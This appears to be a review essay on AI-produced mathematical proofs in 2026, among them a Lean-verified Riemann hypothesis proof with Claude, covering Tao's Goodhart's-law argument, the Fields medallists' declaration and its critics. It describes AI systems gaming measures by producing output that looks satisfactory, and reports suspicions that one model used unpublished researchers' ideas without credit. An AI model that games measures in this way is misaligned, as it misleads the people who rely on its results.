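1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not some easier one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's.
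4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein's checks of it took hours and found no errors.

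These checks make the theorem more secure than almost any proof that only people have read, but the explanation for human readers is much less complete. With help from three AI systems, Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide that tries to present the argument in the ordinary style of number theory. Its second version reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen statements. The guide proves none of the thirteen outright, so anyone who wants the whole argument still has to read the Lean code.

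David Eisenbud objected to accepting the Riemann hypothesis on numerical evidence because it would teach nobody why the hypothesis was true. The same objection now applies to a proof. Wilf expected the mathematician's proof to supply the explanation, but here the machine helped produce a complete proof, and people still have to do most of the explaining.

### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

The Riemann proof came at the end of a crowded year. Liu lists these results among others:

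| Month in 2026 | Result | Form of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's model Astra solves ten open problems | Lean proofs of all ten. Some researchers suspected that key ideas came from their unpublished work |
| August | Alpöge and Claude answer a 1947 question about the six-dimensional sphere | A 108-page manuscript, later formalised in Lean |
| September | OpenAI shows that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid | About 230,000 lines of Lean. Critics disputed the credit and the wording of the formal statement |
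| October | OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems | About half unverified at release. Three withdrawn and fourteen revised within days |
| November | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge post a proof of breakdown without an outside force | About 600,000 lines of Lean, with a numerical part not yet released |

Scientific American described the September result as solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Liu considers the version with an outside force much easier and less interesting than the one without.

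Tao had told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". In the essay based on that lecture, he sets aside the question of what AI can do and supposes that it will soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks. Evidence for that assumption was already accumulating. In an independent trial called First Proof, mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. At least one of four AI systems solved seven of them to the referees' satisfaction, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars a problem.

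Tao begins with the goals of mathematics. Mathematicians want to solve problems, but also to develop theories, train students, understand the world and sustain a community. For centuries these goals advanced together. Solving a hard problem usually required a new technique, which attracted other mathematicians and eventually reached students through textbooks. The number of solved problems was therefore a good proxy for progress on the other goals, and nobody had to spell those out.

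The next step in the argument is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Tao thinks AI is especially likely to trigger it. The systems optimise for output that looks satisfactory, which makes them good at finding gaps between a measure and the thing it measures. AI companies also have a financial reason to pursue results they can announce. If a machine solves a problem without creating a technique that anyone learns, the number of solved problems rises without progress on the other goals.

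To find out what mathematicians really want from problem solving, Tao starts with "solve as many problems as possible" and repairs the goal each time it fails. Too many wrong proofs would satisfy it, so somebody must verify them. A verified proof may be unreadable, so somebody must write it up. The repairs end in a path of five stages from open problem to settled theory:

1. Somebody produces a proof.
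2. People or programs verify it.
3. Somebody writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. The community digests and accepts it, through referees and through people who use it in their own work.
5. Textbook writers and others work it into the standard theory, often with a better proof than the first one.

Only the first stage was ever an explicit goal. While proofs were scarce, the later stages could keep up. AI speeds up the first two stages most, so proofs will pile up for the people who do the rest. Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce, and Tao expects them to cope badly with abundance. In October, for example, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts, about half of which no one had yet verified.

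Writing up a proof is harder to automate than it looks, because an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma in a human proof lets readers see where the author struggled. Tao learned to think like the analyst Jean Bourgain by working through Bourgain's difficult papers, and suspects he would have learned less from a perfectly smooth text.

He concludes that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and organising. He endorses the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union supports and which asks authors to disclose their tools and credit their sources. His own rule is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof. By that rule, the Riemann proof was correct but not ready to publish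 in November.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the last stages will stay slow and human. Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof more than 200-fold in five days, and finding a better proof than the first is part of Tao's fifth stage. But a student still cannot learn from a shorter Lean file, and Tao's fourth stage is by definition people coming to accept and use a result.

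### The declaration and its critics

In September, days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that AI companies treat mathematical problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians solve them to reach "conceptual understanding and insight", and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could "destroy fertile ground". They also complained that companies rushed to announce results without proper write-ups or credit for earlier work. But they said AI could speed up genuine understanding, depending on the decisions of the people who control it.

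More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, also wrote to its president that month asking for an AI "emergency". Another 500 mathematicians endorsed that letter, which was mainly about AI's danger to humanity.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, agreed that there was a crisis but did not sign the declaration because he objected to its account of why people do mathematics (Gowers, 2026, *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*). Some mathematicians solve problems to understand, and others seek understanding to solve problems. Gowers is closer to the second group and does not want to tell them their temperament is wrong. His objection weakens the declaration's claim to speak for everyone. It also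 suggests that those who most enjoy solving problems have the most to lose, since AI competes with them directly.

*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two sharper criticisms. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, finds it naive to complain that companies have commercial aims. He adds that universities spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they published, so they can hardly blame machines for producing papers efficiently. Tao accepts much of this in his essay, but the declaration proposes no change to how universities hire.

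Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, in effect makes the calculator argument. He says that finding longitude was once a great scientific problem, that satellite navigation now solves it for anyone, and that nobody mourns the lost skill. The example is apt, since Maskelyne's human computers worked on that problem. But a sailor wants to know where the ship is, so any reliable method will do, whereas someone who studies the primes usually wants to know why they behave as they do. A certificate that a statement is true answers only part of that question. Nguyen's argument works better for engineers and for mathematicians who only need to use a theorem.

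Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, distinguishes two views of progress that these critics tend to mix. In one, mathematics advances by solving a list of major problems, which AI has been very good at. In the other, mathematics is open-ended, and people's purposes and experience help decide what counts as an advance.

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT are the most hopeful. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), they accept that an AI system can produce a decent result within an hour, and expect mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication lists. They would hire people based on talks, discussions and oral examinations. They also see new work for mathematicians in interpreting AI's results, repairing mistakes in the existing literature and teaching.

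They argue that paid jobs will remain because people will always want other people to interpret and teach mathematics. That is plausible, but it gives little idea of how many jobs there will be. They also point out that donors have permanently endowed some posts and that universities change slowly. Those facts would protect people already in mathematics for a while, but they don't show that society will need as many mathematicians in future.

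### Can AI build new theory?

In August, Schneier and Rafi wrote that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. They argued that AI's successes were either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques, and that no system had developed a substantial new framework to solve a problem. Their list included an attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis.

Three months later there was a proof. Their general comparison with experienced mathematicians no longer held, at least for solving problems. The narrower claim about theory is harder to judge. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, and Tao's first impression was similar. That sounds like recombination on a very large scale. But the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "the new ideas in this proof", and nobody can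 say how new they are until people have understood them.

A human also guided the proof. According to Quanta Magazine, Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Schneier and Rafi themselves expected AI to become capable of new theory "sooner rather than later". If a system can settle the best-known problem in the subject by combining existing theories, the difference between combining theories and inventing them protects mathematicians less than it seemed to in August.

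### What has opened up and what people have lost

A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis held. The hypothesis has now been proved, so the test is guaranteed to be right. Until November, the only efficient tests known to be always right without assuming the hypothesis were slower. Mathematicians have proved many other theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these now hold without that assumption.

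The AI results have given people more to explain, as Wilf would have expected. Mathematicians have analysed the structure of the new Hadamard matrices and written a self-contained account of the six-dimensional sphere. AI also helps people check proofs. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis without AI, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Another expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

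The losses are mostly in learning and motivation. Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11 and began by looking at cubes:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 |
| Differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | |
| Second differences | 12 | 18 | 24 | | |
| Third differences | 6 | 6 | | | |

The last row is constant, and Gowers found that the same happens with every power. Prony's adders had relied on this fact two centuries earlier. The attempt on Fermat failed, but when the topic came up later at school, Gowers understood it much better than someone who had only read about it. A child who asks an AI system can get the whole explanation in seconds and miss those hours of working it out. Tao therefore wants tight limits on AI in the training of young mathematicians.

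Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, compare the change with the arrival of handheld calculators, which altered what schools counted as basic competence. They suggest that fluency may come to mean knowing which tasks to carry out and why. They would teach students to pose problems and criticise arguments. Their plan depends on Cordasco's view that people can learn to judge work without producing it, a view still unproven for mathematics.

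Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher in India, describes the loss of motivation in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026). Sadhukhan used AI heavily for a few papers, and they brought far less happiness than struggling with a problem for months. Strong mathematicians used to leave room for others because they had no time for every question. If AI takes the smaller questions, a beginner may have trouble finding one where a personal contribution counts. Sadhukhan fears that some fields could lose the people who read and teach them, even though their papers remain available. This happened to foliations when Thurston worked too fast, but he was one person working in one field, while AI could affect many.

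*The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026), an economist's reply to the declaration, compares the worry to the loss of browsing library shelves, where people used to find a better book beside the one they wanted. Mathematicians may also be sharing less. Liu describes a group who keep their ideas secret until a paper is finished, because anyone with an AI system might complete the work first.

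The later stages of Tao's path were under strain before 2026. ArXiv, where mathematicians and other scientists post papers before journals accept them, received about 24,200 submissions in October 2024. A year later its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, partly because AI had made such papers quick to write.

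Websites that collect open mathematical problems, such as the database of Erdős's questions, have a backlog of proofs to check. Tao reports that these sites already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to check them, and several submitters have said they are not qualified to do so.
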